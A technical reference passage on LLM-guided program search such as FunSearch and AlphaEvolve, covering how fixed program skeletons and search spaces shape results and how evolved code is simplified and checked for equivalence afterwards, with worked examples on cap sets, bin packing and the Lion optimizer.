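Sometimes the data cannot distinguish the law from another formula at all. In the three materials-science problems, the temperature *T* always rises in step with the strain *ε* (how far the material is stretched), with *T* = 273 + 500*ε* in both the training and the test data. On one of them, the version of AgenticEvolve without experiments chose a formula that contains no temperature. The law itself can be written with the same number of nodes if its constants are merged:

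- chosen formula, 15 nodes: *ε*(*ε*²(4319*ε* − 305.5) − 195.1) + 14.00
- law, 15 nodes: *ε*³(8.638*T* − 2664) − 0.3902*T* + 120.5

The two formulas agree on every data point, apart from rounding, so we cannot choose between them by accuracy or size. They disagree when temperature and strain vary separately. At a strain of 0.1 and a temperature of 400, the first gives about −5.4 and the second about −34.8. Peng and colleagues counted the first formula as exact because they judged these problems only along the line that the data follow, but they note that this formula does not recover the effect of temperature.

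Schmidt and Lipson had a similar problem with their double pendulum. When they used only data from fast, chaotic motion, the search settled on conservation of angular momentum. That law is simpler than the energy law, but it holds only approximately for the pendulum, at high speeds where gravity matters little. When they used only slow swings, the search settled on small-angle approximations. After they combined the two sets of data, the search found the exact energy laws within several hours.

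## What does fixing part of the program in advance do?

A skeleton fixes part of the program in advance, which limits what the model can write, whereas a length penalty favours shorter programs after the model has written them. LLM-SR uses a small skeleton, a fixed routine for fitting constants.

### The cap set skeleton

The vectors in a cap set have entries 0, 1 and 2. Three of them lie on a line if they add up to zero in every coordinate, counting modulo 3 (so that 1 + 2 = 0). The skeleton that Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote for this problem builds a cap set one vector at a time. This condensed version does the same thing:

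```python
def solve(n):
  vectors = list(itertools.product((0, 1, 2), repeat=n))
  vectors.sort(key=lambda v: priority(v, n), reverse=True)
  cap_set, blocked = [], set()
  for v in vectors:
    if v in blocked:
      continue
    for u in cap_set:
      blocked.add(tuple((-a - b) % 3 for a, b in zip(u, v)))
    cap_set.append(v)
  return cap_set

def priority(v, n):
  return 0.0
```

The search may rewrite only `priority`, which takes one vector and returns a number. The `solve` function stays fixed. It sorts all 3ⁿ vectors from highest to lowest priority, then goes through the list once, adding every vector that isn't blocked to the set. Any two vectors lie on a line with exactly one third vector, so each time `solve` adds a vector, it blocks the third vector on every line through the new vector and one already in the set.

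The starting version of `priority` gives every vector the same number, so the vectors stay in dictionary order. In two dimensions, the loop adds 00, 01, 10 and 11 and skips the other five. Four is the largest possible size. In *n* dimensions, it adds the 2ⁿ vectors that contain no 2. That makes 8 in three dimensions, where the largest cap set has 9. One line of code closes the gap:

```python
def priority(v, n):
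  return v[2] == (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2) % 3
```

Python sorts `True` above `False`, so the loop first considers the nine vectors whose last entry equals the sum of the squares of the other two, modulo 3. No three of them lie on a line, so the loop accepts all nine.

In eight dimensions, the starting version gives 256 vectors. The largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496, and FunSearch's best function gives 512.

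### What the skeleton guarantees and what it hides

Every set that `solve` returns is a valid cap set, and would be even if `priority` returned random numbers, because the loop never adds a blocked vector. The evaluator in the full skeleton, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues print in their supplement, counts the vectors without checking them. A model that wrote the whole program would have to get the check right itself. A set of 512 vectors contains 130,816 pairs, and one overlooked line would invalidate the set.

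The guarantee covers validity but not quality. Even with the skeleton, only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 vectors.

The skeleton also focuses the model on one function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that without it the model would re-create familiar code and have more chances to break the program. FunSearch leaves the loop and the evaluator out of the prompt, which contains little more than two earlier versions of `priority`.

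When the search can change only one function, a reader also has little evolved code to study. The `priority` function used to build the 512-vector set has 33 lines of code, and the skeleton's `solve` function has 13. But the skeleton does not limit the length of `priority`, so keeping it short still requires a tie-break, a penalty or a limit.

To know which vectors are in the set, the reader also has to understand the fixed part, because `priority` only ranks the 6,561 vectors in eight dimensions and the loop then skips more than nine tenths of them. To describe the set without the loop, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had to write a separate program by hand, which lists the vectors in four groups of 128.

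Knowing the loop can also make `priority` easier to read. Only the order of the priorities matters, so a reader doesn't need to know why a score starts at a particular number.

After reading an evolved program, Romera-Paredes and colleagues narrowed the skeleton for admissible sets so that it builds only symmetric ones. The new skeleton has more than 60 lines, including a table of 35 forbidden combinations, while the evolved function that produced the record set of 237,984 vectors has 18. If we count only the evolved code, this program looks simpler than the one for the 512-vector cap set, but a reader has much more to learn before the 18 lines make sense. A fair measure of size should include the skeleton, or at least report it separately. But people wrote the skeleton, and a reader needs to understand it only once to use it in reading every function from the same search.

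Writing the fixed part can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that steered it toward valid solutions.

### One function, a fixed formula or a whole file

The user can leave more or less of the program open. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give an example from Google's data centres in which the open part is one short function. When a job arrives, the scheduling system finds the machines that can run it, and the function gives each of them a score. Let *c* be the job's processor demand divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and *m* the same ratio for memory. The evolved score is

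−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 32 GB free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.125 and scores −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which keeps its free processors and memory in balance. On the second machine, it would leave 2 processors and 28 GB free, and much of that memory might go unused because so few processors remain.

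The function only ranks machines that the system has already approved, so it cannot send a job to a machine that cannot run it. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. They chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

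*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) fixes less in advance. It searches for quantum error-correcting codes, which spread information over many fragile quantum bits so that errors can be detected and repaired. A fixed algebraic formula turns two polynomials, *A* and *B*, into a code, and the evolved program chooses the polynomials' terms for any given code size.

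The formula ensures that the code's error checks are compatible with one another, but it does not guarantee a good code. About 30% of the new programs failed a first test because they produced no code that could store information at both of two small sizes. At first the search also settled on programs that set *A* equal to *B*, which give codes that can store a lot of information but correct no errors. The usual estimation method missed this flaw, and in one case it put a code's distance, a measure of error protection, at up to 14 when the true value was 2. Cruz-Benito and colleagues needed an exact calculation to catch the problem.

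They then loosened the formula by adding two more polynomials, so the checks were no longer guaranteed to be compatible. For one small size, only about 10% of random choices gave compatible checks, so the evaluator had to test every candidate for compatibility. The looser formula yielded 368 codes, compared with 97 from the original, but on their main measure of quality its best code only equalled the best known code of 144 quantum bits.

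AlphaEvolve can let the search change an entire file. The user puts special comments around the blocks that the search may change, and the rest of the code serves as the skeleton. Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch evolves up to 10 to 20 lines and AlphaEvolve up to hundreds, though FunSearch's function for cap sets has 33 lines. To avoid rewriting hundreds of lines each time, the model usually returns only the passages it changes.

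| Search | Fixed by the user | Written by the search | What the fixed part guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, cap sets | loop that builds the set | priority of each vector | a valid cap set |
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | choice of suitable machines | score of each machine | a machine that can run the job |
| Quantum codes, two polynomials | formula for the code | terms of the polynomials | compatible checks |
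| Quantum codes, four polynomials | looser formula | terms of the polynomials | nothing about the checks |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix multiplication | evaluator and code outside the marked blocks | most of a search algorithm | little, so the evaluator must check the result |

The last row also differs in what the program does. A `priority` function describes a cap set, so reading it can reveal something about the set, whereas a search algorithm only looks for a solution, so reading it shows how the search works. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that construct a solution directly suit problems with highly symmetric solutions, because such programs tend to be concise, and that evolved search algorithms suit other problems. A user who wants to understand the solution therefore has a reason to try direct construction first.

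### The test of FunSearch's skeleton

In the ablation test described earlier, the complete FunSearch system found the full admissible set in two of five runs, while the version without a skeleton never found it.

This version differed less from the complete system than its name suggests. In the complete system, the skeleton lists the 2,432 candidates for this problem, each of which stands for a family of symmetric vectors. It scores each candidate with `priority` and adds them greedily. Without the skeleton, the model had to write a function that returned the candidates as an ordered list, and a greedy procedure still built the set from that list. Both versions rejected invalid vectors, so the test measures the benefit of scoring one vector at a time, not of guaranteeing a valid set.

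Scoring is probably easier for the model because a scoring function cannot leave out a candidate. A function that returns a list has to generate the candidates itself, and if it leaves out some that the full set needs, reordering the rest cannot make up for them.

Two successes in five runs with the skeleton, against none in five without it, is weak evidence that the skeleton helps. If the skeleton made no difference and two of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, both would fall in the group with the skeleton 22% of the time. A method that succeeds in 45% of its runs will still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, so the version without a skeleton could be as good as the complete system. If each group had ten runs and the proportions stayed the same, with four successes against none, the 22% would drop to about 4%.

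The sizes of the sets are more informative than the count of complete ones, since every run has a size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the average size over five runs and, based on this, called the skeleton and feeding good programs back particularly critical. This makes it more likely that the skeleton helped on this problem, but the comparison covers only one problem and one model, Codey, which is weak by current standards. A newer model might have little trouble listing 2,432 candidates.

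The experiment that replaced the language model with random edits also hints that the skeleton helps. Those runs never found the full set, but they did better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected. The researchers credit other parts of the method, such as the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. They did not run random edits without a skeleton, so this explanation rests on their judgement.

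### The test of whole-file evolution

Novikov and colleagues ran a test in the opposite direction. The task was to find procedures that multiply matrices using fewer multiplications, such as one that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The starting program was a standard algorithm that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce a "loss", which measures how far the numbers are from a correct procedure. The complete system could change most of this program, while a restricted version could change only the loss function.

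The complete system did better, averaged over several matrix sizes and three runs. Novikov and colleagues say each component they tested contributed significantly, but they show the results only in a plot and give no numbers in the text.

One of the evolved programs is 150 lines longer than the starting program, and 73 of these lines are in the loss function. The other 77 lines change how the algorithm sets its starting numbers and updates them, add random noise, and widen the choice of settings. The restricted version could not have made any of the changes in those 77 lines.

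The test does not show that skeletons are bad in general. Its skeleton left only the loss function open, and one that left the update rule open might have done better or worse. The complete system also had a kind of skeleton, because it started from a working human-written program, although it could depart from it. Novikov and colleagues did not compare how readable the resulting programs were. Readability matters less for matrix multiplication, since users want the procedure with 48 multiplications and can discard the program that found it.

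The two ablation results are therefore compatible. FunSearch used a small model to write short functions that describe a solution, and a skeleton probably helped that model avoid mistakes. AlphaEvolve used stronger models to improve a long search algorithm, where a good change could be almost anywhere in the file.

### What a skeleton rules out

Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed skeleton may limit which programs the search can find. In their bin packing skeleton, for example, `heuristic` receives only the current item and the bins with room for it, so it cannot take earlier items or full bins into account.

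Suppose bins hold 150 units, an item of size 50 arrives, and the only bin in use that still has room contains one other item of size 50. The new item can join it or go into an empty bin. The better choice depends on what comes next:

| Items so far | Next items | Bins used if the item joins the other one | Bins used if it goes into an empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mix of 50s and 100s | 100, 100 | 3 | 2 |
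| only 50s | 50 | 1 | 2 |

The counts leave out the bins that were already full. In the first row, keeping the two items apart leaves two gaps of 100, which the next two items fill exactly. In the second row, all three items of size 50 fit into one bin.

The function receives the same input in both cases, so it makes the same choice and wastes a bin in one of them. A function with access to earlier items could predict that more items of size 100 were coming. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier work with genetic programming in which a memory of past items helped heuristics beat best fit. A search inside their skeleton is unlikely to find such a heuristic, however many programs it tries, because the function's inputs don't include past items.

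The cap set skeleton has a similar restriction. It computes every priority before it adds the first vector, so `priority` cannot respond to the vectors already chosen. Here Romera-Paredes and colleagues did try a looser version, in which programs could take the current set into account in more sophisticated ways, and it did no better. They were surprised that such simple functions did so well. The looser version has a larger space of programs, so the search may have missed a better one.

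In other bin packing experiments, the search scored heuristics on problems with 5,000 items, and the researchers tested them on problems with 10,000. They deliberately excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, since such functions might work only on problems of the size used in the search.

### How much the search space matters

A skeleton is one way to set the search space, the collection of solutions a search could in principle find. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) argue that the choice of this space matters far more than the search method in searches for better mathematical bounds.

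Researchers compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system. The second asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. The third asked for programs in rounds and put a few randomly chosen working programs from each round into the prompts for the next. The second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the third did so on six.

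Gideoni and colleagues then changed the search space and ran all three methods again. One problem asks for the lowest possible upper bound on a constant in Fourier analysis. In the original set-up, the evaluator builds a function from four terms, whose coefficients the search chooses, and computes the bound that follows from it. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. For three other problems they made the space smaller. The ranges cover the results of the three methods:

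| Problem | Narrower space | Result | Wider space | Result | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier constant | four terms | 0.3521 | eight terms | 0.3482 | lower |
| Sum of the radii of 26 circles in a square | no radius above 0.1 | 2.514 | any radius | 2.632–2.636 | higher |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | functions with 10 steps | 0.867–0.868 | any number of steps | 0.874–0.896 | higher |
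| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | functions with 10 steps | 0.3824 | any number of steps | 0.3810–0.3812 | lower |

The best bound for the Fourier constant before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. Searching with four terms lowered it by 0.0002, and allowing eight terms lowered it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much. People made the change from four terms to eight, since none of the three methods can alter the evaluator.

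A restriction that looks harmless can limit the result however good the search method is. In the circle problem, good solutions contain circles with radii of up to about 0.13, so a user who capped the radius at 0.1, guessing that no circle would need more, would have ruled out all of them.

The results do not fully support the claim that the method matters little. On the autocorrelation problem with any number of steps, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.896 and the method with independent programs reached 0.874, a gap about as large as the effect of the restriction. On another problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, the three methods found between 402 and 438, while AlphaEvolve found 593. Gideoni and colleagues say AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of the differences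 between methods may be due to chance.

Expert knowledge in the prompt can act as a looser skeleton that suggests a structure without enforcing it. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes hints such as placing larger circles toward the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints made the two simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt had been tuned to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make.

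Narrowing the space can also help, as it did with the symmetric admissible sets. The general skeleton would have to list all 3²⁴ vectors in 24 dimensions, about 282 billion. The symmetric skeleton lists 7⁸ combinations, about 5.8 million, which a computer can handle. Narrowing helped because the larger space was too big to search and the smaller one still contained very good solutions. In the circle problem, the search could already handle the larger space, and the restriction only removed the best solutions.

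A user cannot always tell in advance which case applies, but comparing the results of several searches can help. All three methods stopped at exactly 0.3521 on the Fourier problem, as AlphaEvolve had. When different methods get stuck at the same value, the part the user fixed is probably limiting them, and loosening it is a better use of the budget than running the search for longer.

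## How can evolved code be simplified after the search?

After the search, the user can simplify the best program by making one small change at a time and undoing any change that breaks it.

### The procedure

The user first freezes the winner by saving a copy of the program and its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The rest is a cycle:

1. Delete parts that can go without changing any output.
2. Merge constants and branches that do the same job.
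3. Ask a language model to rename the variables, restructure the code and document it.
4. Run the new version on the saved inputs. If the outputs match, keep it. If not, go back to the last version that passed.

The user repeats the cycle until a whole round brings no improvement. Deletion should come before the language model edits the code, because the model may give dead code sensible names and a comment, which make it look important.

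How much the code can change depends on which outputs the user saves. The bin packing skeleton, for example, uses the scores from `heuristic` only to choose a bin. Saving the chosen bins lets the user replace the formula with any other that leads to the same choices, while saving the scores allows little more than rearranging it.

The second step can matter even when the code has no dead lines. For example, two adjustments in the penalty formula from Zhang and colleagues cancel out.

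### Delta debugging

Delta debugging automates the deletions. Andreas Zeller developed it around 1999 to find which of many changes had broken a program, and the same idea can find which lines a program needs. It starts by deleting large blocks rather than single lines. In a simplified form, it deletes the first half of the program and runs the test. If the test fails, it restores that half and deletes the second. If neither half can be deleted, it tries quarters, then eighths, down to single lines. Whenever the test passes, it starts again with the shorter program.

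Suppose a program has 64 lines and needs only the first four. At each step, the program fails without its first half and passes without its second half, so it shrinks to 32, 16, 8 and then 4 lines in eight tests. Six more tests show that none of the remaining lines can be deleted. Testing each line separately would have taken 64 tests.

The method can miss lines that can only be removed together. If a program adds `item` to the score near the top and subtracts it near the bottom, deleting either line alone changes the result, but deleting both does not. Delta debugging finds such a pair only if both lines fall into a block that it can delete.

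It also does not simplify the short bin packing heuristic from the start of this reference. Simplifying that program takes algebra, because all six of its statements are necessary. For example, without the line that multiplies the tightest bin's score by the item's size, an item of 50 no longer goes into a bin with 62 units left when the alternative is an empty bin.

### Working out what the bin packing heuristic does

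The following derivation comes from the printed code, not from the paper. Let *b* be a bin's remaining capacity. Every bin except the tightest scores

1000 − *b*(*b* − item)

As *b* grows, both *b* and *b* − item grow, so the score falls. The best of these bins is always the one with the least room, so the heuristic only chooses between the tightest bin and the next tightest. The code also scores the other bins, but they don't affect the choice.

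Let *g* be the gap that the item would leave in the tightest bin. That bin scores

item × (1000 − (item + *g*) × *g*) − *g*⁴

Suppose the item has size 50 and the next tightest bin is an empty one with 150 units. The empty bin scores 1000 − 150 × 100 = −14,000. The tightest bin scores −7,936 if the gap is 12 and −19,511 if the gap is 13, so the heuristic puts the item in the tightest bin when the gap is 12 but in the empty bin when it is 13.

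We can repeat this calculation for every item size in the test data. When the alternative is an empty bin, the heuristic comes down to five thresholds:

| Item size | Largest gap it accepts |
|---|---|
| 20–38 | 13 |
| 39–59 | 12 |
| 60–74 | 11 |
| 75–88 | 10 |
| 89–100 | 9 |

The threshold can be lower if the next tightest bin is already in use. For an item of size 50, it drops from 12 to 11 when that bin has 122 units or fewer left. For every item size and alternative bin, the heuristic accepts a gap of up to 8 and refuses a gap of 14 or more.

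Comparing the two scores and moving the terms around gives a new program. It returns the chosen bin directly, so it also replaces the step in the skeleton that looks for the highest score:

```python
def choose_bin(item, bins):
  tightest, second = np.argsort(bins, kind="stable")[:2]
  gap = bins[tightest] - item
  room = bins[second]
  cost = item**2 * gap + item * gap**2 + gap**4
  limit = 1000 * (item - 1) + room * (room - item)
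  return tightest if cost <= limit else second
```

The new program makes the same choices as the original if at least two bins have room for the item, except when the two bins score exactly the same. In that case the original takes whichever comes first in the array. Both programs have seven lines, so line count doesn't measure the improvement, which is that a reader can now see that only two bins matter and that the decision depends on the gap.

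A reader can also see a weakness in the heuristic, which checks how tightly the item fits into the first bin but never checks the second. Suppose an item of 50 arrives when two bins have 64 and 65 units left and the rest are empty. The heuristic skips the first bin because the gap would be 14, then puts the item into the second, where the gap is 15. No item is smaller than 20, so neither gap can be filled, and the heuristic wastes one unit more than if it had used the first bin. A rule that skipped every bin where the item would leave a gap too small to fill would avoid this, and a user could start a new search from such a rule.

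A much shorter version is possible if the user accepts some different choices:

```python
def choose_bin(item, bins):
  tightest, second = np.argsort(bins, kind="stable")[:2]
  return tightest if bins[tightest] - item <= 11 else second
```

The simplified version can differ from the original only when the gap is between 9 and 13. Running the evaluator is the only way to tell whether these differences lead to using more bins.

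### Rebuilding the cap set by hand

For the cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, Romera-Paredes and colleagues started with the program's output rather than its code, looking at the vectors in the order the program had added them. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five nonzero entries. An unordered list would have hidden this pattern.

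The set contains half of the 256 vectors without zeros. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the evolved `priority` function, which repeatedly tests whether a vector has equal entries in positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, or 3 and 5, counting from 0. They called each such match a reflection and found that, of the vectors without zeros, the set contains exactly those with at least two reflections.

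The code bears this out. For a vector without zeros, `priority` starts from 8 + 8² = 72, multiplies by 1.5 for each reflection, adds 8, and multiplies by 1.5 again for each reflection in the first two pairs:

| Reflections | Priority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 564.75 |
| 2 | 255 or 382.5 |
| 1 | 116 or 174 |
| 0 | 80 |

No vector containing a zero gets more than 216. The loop in the skeleton therefore starts with the 128 vectors that have two or three reflections and later skips the other 128. The numbers 72, 8 and 1.5 matter only because they produce this order, so one condition can replace them all.

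Reflections also helped describe the vectors with four and five nonzero entries, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues had to add further conditions, which they found by studying the vectors. The resulting program lists the set directly, without a priority or a loop that skips vectors. It has 27 lines of code, six fewer than the evolved function alone.

The supplement contains a second version that merges two of the four groups. Both groups consist of vectors with four nonzero entries. The first had no condition on reflections, and the second required exactly one. No vector in the first group has any reflections, and every candidate for the second has at least one, so the single condition "at most one reflection" covers both groups and produces the same set.

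This version could be compared with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, which has 112 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote the Hill cap in the same style, as 32 vectors without zeros plus 80 vectors with three nonzero entries. The 32 are half of all vectors without zeros, and they again share a condition on reflections. The two programs look very similar, which raises the question of whether the pattern continues in higher dimensions. The evolved function would not have suggested this comparison, because it describes an order of preference rather than a set.

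### How Lion went from 21 statements to six

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for better optimizers and found one called Lion. They used random changes instead of a language model, but their clean-up closely matches the procedure above.

The search in "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" started from AdamW, a standard optimizer, and each change inserted, deleted or altered a single statement. A large improvement may need several such changes, so programs were allowed to keep statements that had no effect yet. In five runs, about 70% of statements were redundant by the end. Removing them cuts a program to about a third of its length on average.

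Chen and colleagues removed these statements automatically. Their tool goes through the program and records, for each variable, which statements it depends on. Any statement that none of the returned variables depends on can go. Together with some tidying, this took the program behind Lion from 21 statements to 12. They then made further changes by hand:

| In the 12-statement program | Change | Same behaviour? |
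|---|---|---|
| a hyperbolic cosine, stored in `m` | deleted | yes, because the next step overwrites `m` before using it |
| `m` divided by the square root of `m` squared (three statements) | replaced by the sign of `m` | yes, unless `m` is exactly zero |
| a factor of 0.0002 on the learning rate | left to the user's setting | yes, if the user sets it accordingly |
| a limit on the size of the gradient, and an arcsine | deleted | no |
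| two averaging steps that update the stored momentum | replaced by one | only roughly |

The first row shows a limit of the automatic tool. The program returns `m`, so the tool, which checks a single call, counts the cosine as useful. Only someone who looks at two calls in a row can see that the cosine is never used.

Chen and colleagues deleted the arcsine and the limit on the gradient because they saw no drop in quality without them. The gradient is a list of numbers that measure how the error changes with each weight. The arcsine barely changes small numbers (the arcsine of 0.1 is 0.1002), but the limit can shrink an unusually large gradient, so deleting it changes the optimizer.

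The last row is a merging of constants. The momentum is a running average of past gradients. The evolved program computes it in two steps with the constants 0.9 and 1.109, and substituting one into the other gives

new momentum = 0.002 × gradient + 0.998 × old momentum

Chen and colleagues describe the two steps as equivalent to one with a constant of about 0.99, and Lion uses 0.99. But an average with a constant of 0.998 reaches back about 560 training steps, compared with only about 100 for 0.99. The final optimizer is therefore related to the evolved one but not equivalent to it.

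Lion in its final form, where *λ* is a setting that keeps weights small, is:

- *c* = 0.1 × gradient + 0.9 × momentum
- new weight = weight − learning rate × (sign of *c* + *λ* × weight)
- new momentum = 0.01 × gradient + 0.99 × momentum

Lion stores one array between steps, while AdamW stores two. In one example, training an image model with AdamW required at least 16 of Google's TPU chips to have enough memory, while Lion needed only 8. In this case, simplification also reduced the memory needed to run the program.

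Some of the changes altered the program's behaviour, so the final version needed new tests. During the search, each test took less than 20 minutes on one chip, but the target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore chose among the evolved programs using tasks 10 and then 100 times the size of the original ones, and afterwards tested Lion on large models. An image classifier trained with Lion reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 75.5% with AdamW. On some large language and image-text datasets, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Because these results compare Lion with AdamW rather than with the 12-statement program, they show that the simplified optimizer works but not whether simplification reduced its performance.

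*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, praises Lion as compact and easy to analyse but warns that optimizers found on small tasks need especially careful testing across model sizes.

Chen and colleagues also mention that statements that matter only a little can be deleted automatically by continuing the search without letting it insert new statements. A user of LLM-guided search could do something similar by prompting the model only for shorter versions and rejecting any that are longer or score worse.

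### Extracting shared functions

The hand-written cap set program defines a function that counts reflections and uses it in several places. This is library extraction, which means finding a recurring fragment, naming it and calling it by that name.

The longer of the two FunSearch programs for admissible sets in 12 dimensions contains the expression `0.98 ** (30 - (i % 4))` five times, and each copy has 11 Python tokens. Storing the value once under a short name and using that name five times takes 18 tokens instead of 55, and a reader has to work out the expression only once.

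The expression takes only four values, from 0.545 to 0.580, so replacing it with a constant of 0.56 would simplify the program further. This change would have to pass the test first, because it could make the set smaller. The skeleton adds vectors in order of priority, and the constant would create ties between vectors that the original program ranks differently.

*LILO* (2023) learns libraries of functions by compressing code, and documents the code so that people can interpret the library. The documentation is necessary because a compression algorithm chooses fragments by how much length they save. An extracted function called `f17` may shorten the program but make it harder to read, since the reader has to look up its definition.

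Extraction can also work across a whole population. A search stores thousands of programs, and a fragment that appears in many of the best ones is a good candidate for a named function. FunSearch lets users supply such functions to the model, so the user can add the new function to the skeleton and start another search.

### Asking a language model to refactor

Language models can rename, restructure and document code in one request. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) took 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines from a public collection of textbook algorithms and asked GPT-5.1 to refactor each for readability. They then repeated the request on the model's own output, for five rounds in all. Each request was independent, so the model had no record of having written the code.

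They also made two damaged copies of every file. One had meaningless names and comments, and the other had no comments. The table gives the share of lines that stayed the same in each round:

| Starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Meaningless names | 31% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| No comments | 44% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 89% |

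Most of the rewriting happened in the first two rounds, even though the original files were already tidy. The average file grew from about 56 lines of code to about 73, and from 3.1 methods (Java's term for functions) to about 6, mainly because the model split the code into smaller pieces. Asking this model for readable code did not produce short code, so a user who wants short code has to ask for it. Explanatory comments within the code almost disappeared, falling from 1.3 per file to 0.2. In an evolved program, this could remove a comment that no longer matches the code, but also the only note on why a constant has its value.

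The wording of the request made a large difference. When Peitek and colleagues asked the model to pay special attention to names, the number of lines and methods stayed about the same, so this request suits an evolved program that has already gone through deletion and merging. But the model kept changing names, on about 20% of the lines per round in the original files and 30% in those without comments, so one round of renaming is probably enough.

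Peitek and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal idea of well-written code and moves different versions toward it. Their similarity scores give this only weak support. The original files and the copies without comments contained the same code, but their similarity fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 over five rounds, so the model had turned the same code into noticeably different programs. The similarity between the original files and those with meaningless names hardly rose, from 0.85 to about 0.87. The rewriting converges, but the result depends on the starting point. A user can therefore request several independent versions and keep the clearest.

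For 154 of the files, the researchers could also run existing tests on every version. Of 59,489 tests, 1,070 (1.8%) failed. Some of these failures came from the set-up, because even the untouched files did not pass every test. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The model usually broke a special case, such as an empty input, rather than the whole function. It had no access to the tests, and each round started from the previous round's version even if that version had failed. The procedure described above would have discarded the failing versions, as long as the saved inputs included such special cases.

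This study provides limited evidence about evolved code. The researchers did not measure whether people found the new versions easier to read, and based their impression that the code had improved on spot checks. They also tested only clean, human-written programs, without the leftovers of a long search. The copies with meaningless names come closest to a program like Lion's 21-statement ancestor, which has variables called `v845` and `v968`. In spot checks, the model chose names for these copies that fitted their context.

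Repeating the request too many times can also bring back earlier versions of the code. In an experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, chains of changed programs often fell into short loops. A script that refactors code repeatedly can guard against this by storing every version and stopping when one reappears.

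## How can one tell that a simplified program still behaves the same?

A simplified program can match the original on every saved input and still behave differently elsewhere. The claim that it "does the same" can mean three things, which need different amounts of evidence:

| Claim | Meaning in bin packing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on the search instances | Both programs use the same number of bins | One run of the evaluator |
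| Same output on fresh inputs | Both put each new item into the same bin | Many runs on new inputs |
| Same output on every input | Both would choose the same bin in any situation | A complete test or a proof |

An equal score is weak evidence that two programs behave the same. For example, items of 60, 60, 90 and 90 exactly fill two bins of 150, and two programs can pair the 60s and 90s differently and still score the same. An equal score is enough for a user who only wants to pack items, but a user who reads the simplified program to learn how the original works also needs the outputs to match. Otherwise, they will be learning how a different program works.

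Whether two programs behave the same on every input also depends on which inputs are allowed. In *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026) fix the allowed inputs, the outputs that count, the assumptions about outside software, and the time limit before they compare two programs, so that nobody can change them after finding a disagreement. For the bin packing heuristic, the allowed inputs are items of 20 to 100 units with at least two bins that have room, and the output that counts is the chosen bin, not the scores.

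### Why no method works for all programs

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, point out that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. For any program P, suppose program A returns 0, and program B runs P, ignores the result and returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when P finishes. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

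Particular pairs of programs are often much easier to compare. A time limit removes the halting problem for any single input, because the run either finishes in time or counts as a failure. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, for example, stopped programs for the cap set problem after 30 seconds. If a program uses no random numbers, one run shows what it does on one input, and the remaining difficulty is the number of inputs.

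### Running every case

The original bin packing heuristic always places an item in one of the two tightest bins, so a test case needs only an item and two bins. An item of size *s* fits bins with *s* to 150 units left, which gives (151 − *s*)(152 − *s*) / 2 pairs of bins. An item of size 20 has 8,646 pairs, and an item of size 100 has 1,326. The total for all sizes is 361,206 cases, few enough to run them all.

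The previous section gave two replacements: a rewrite that compares `cost` with `limit`, and a shorter rule that accepts any gap of up to 11. Working through the formulas case by case gives the number of cases in which each one chooses differently from the original:

| Replacement | Tighter bin listed first | Tighter bin listed second |
|---|---|---|
| `cost <= limit` | 0 | 4 |
| gap of up to 11 | 4,764 (1.3%) | 4,764 (1.3%) |

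The four differences in the first row are exact ties. For an item of 31 and bins with 43 and 99 units left, both bins score −5,732. The original picks whichever comes first in the array, while the rewrite always picks the one with less space left. The other ties occur for an item of 46 with bins of 58 and 114, an item of 85 with 95 and 135, and an item of 86 with 96 and 140. The last two can't occur in a real packing, because a bin that already holds an item has at most 130 units left.

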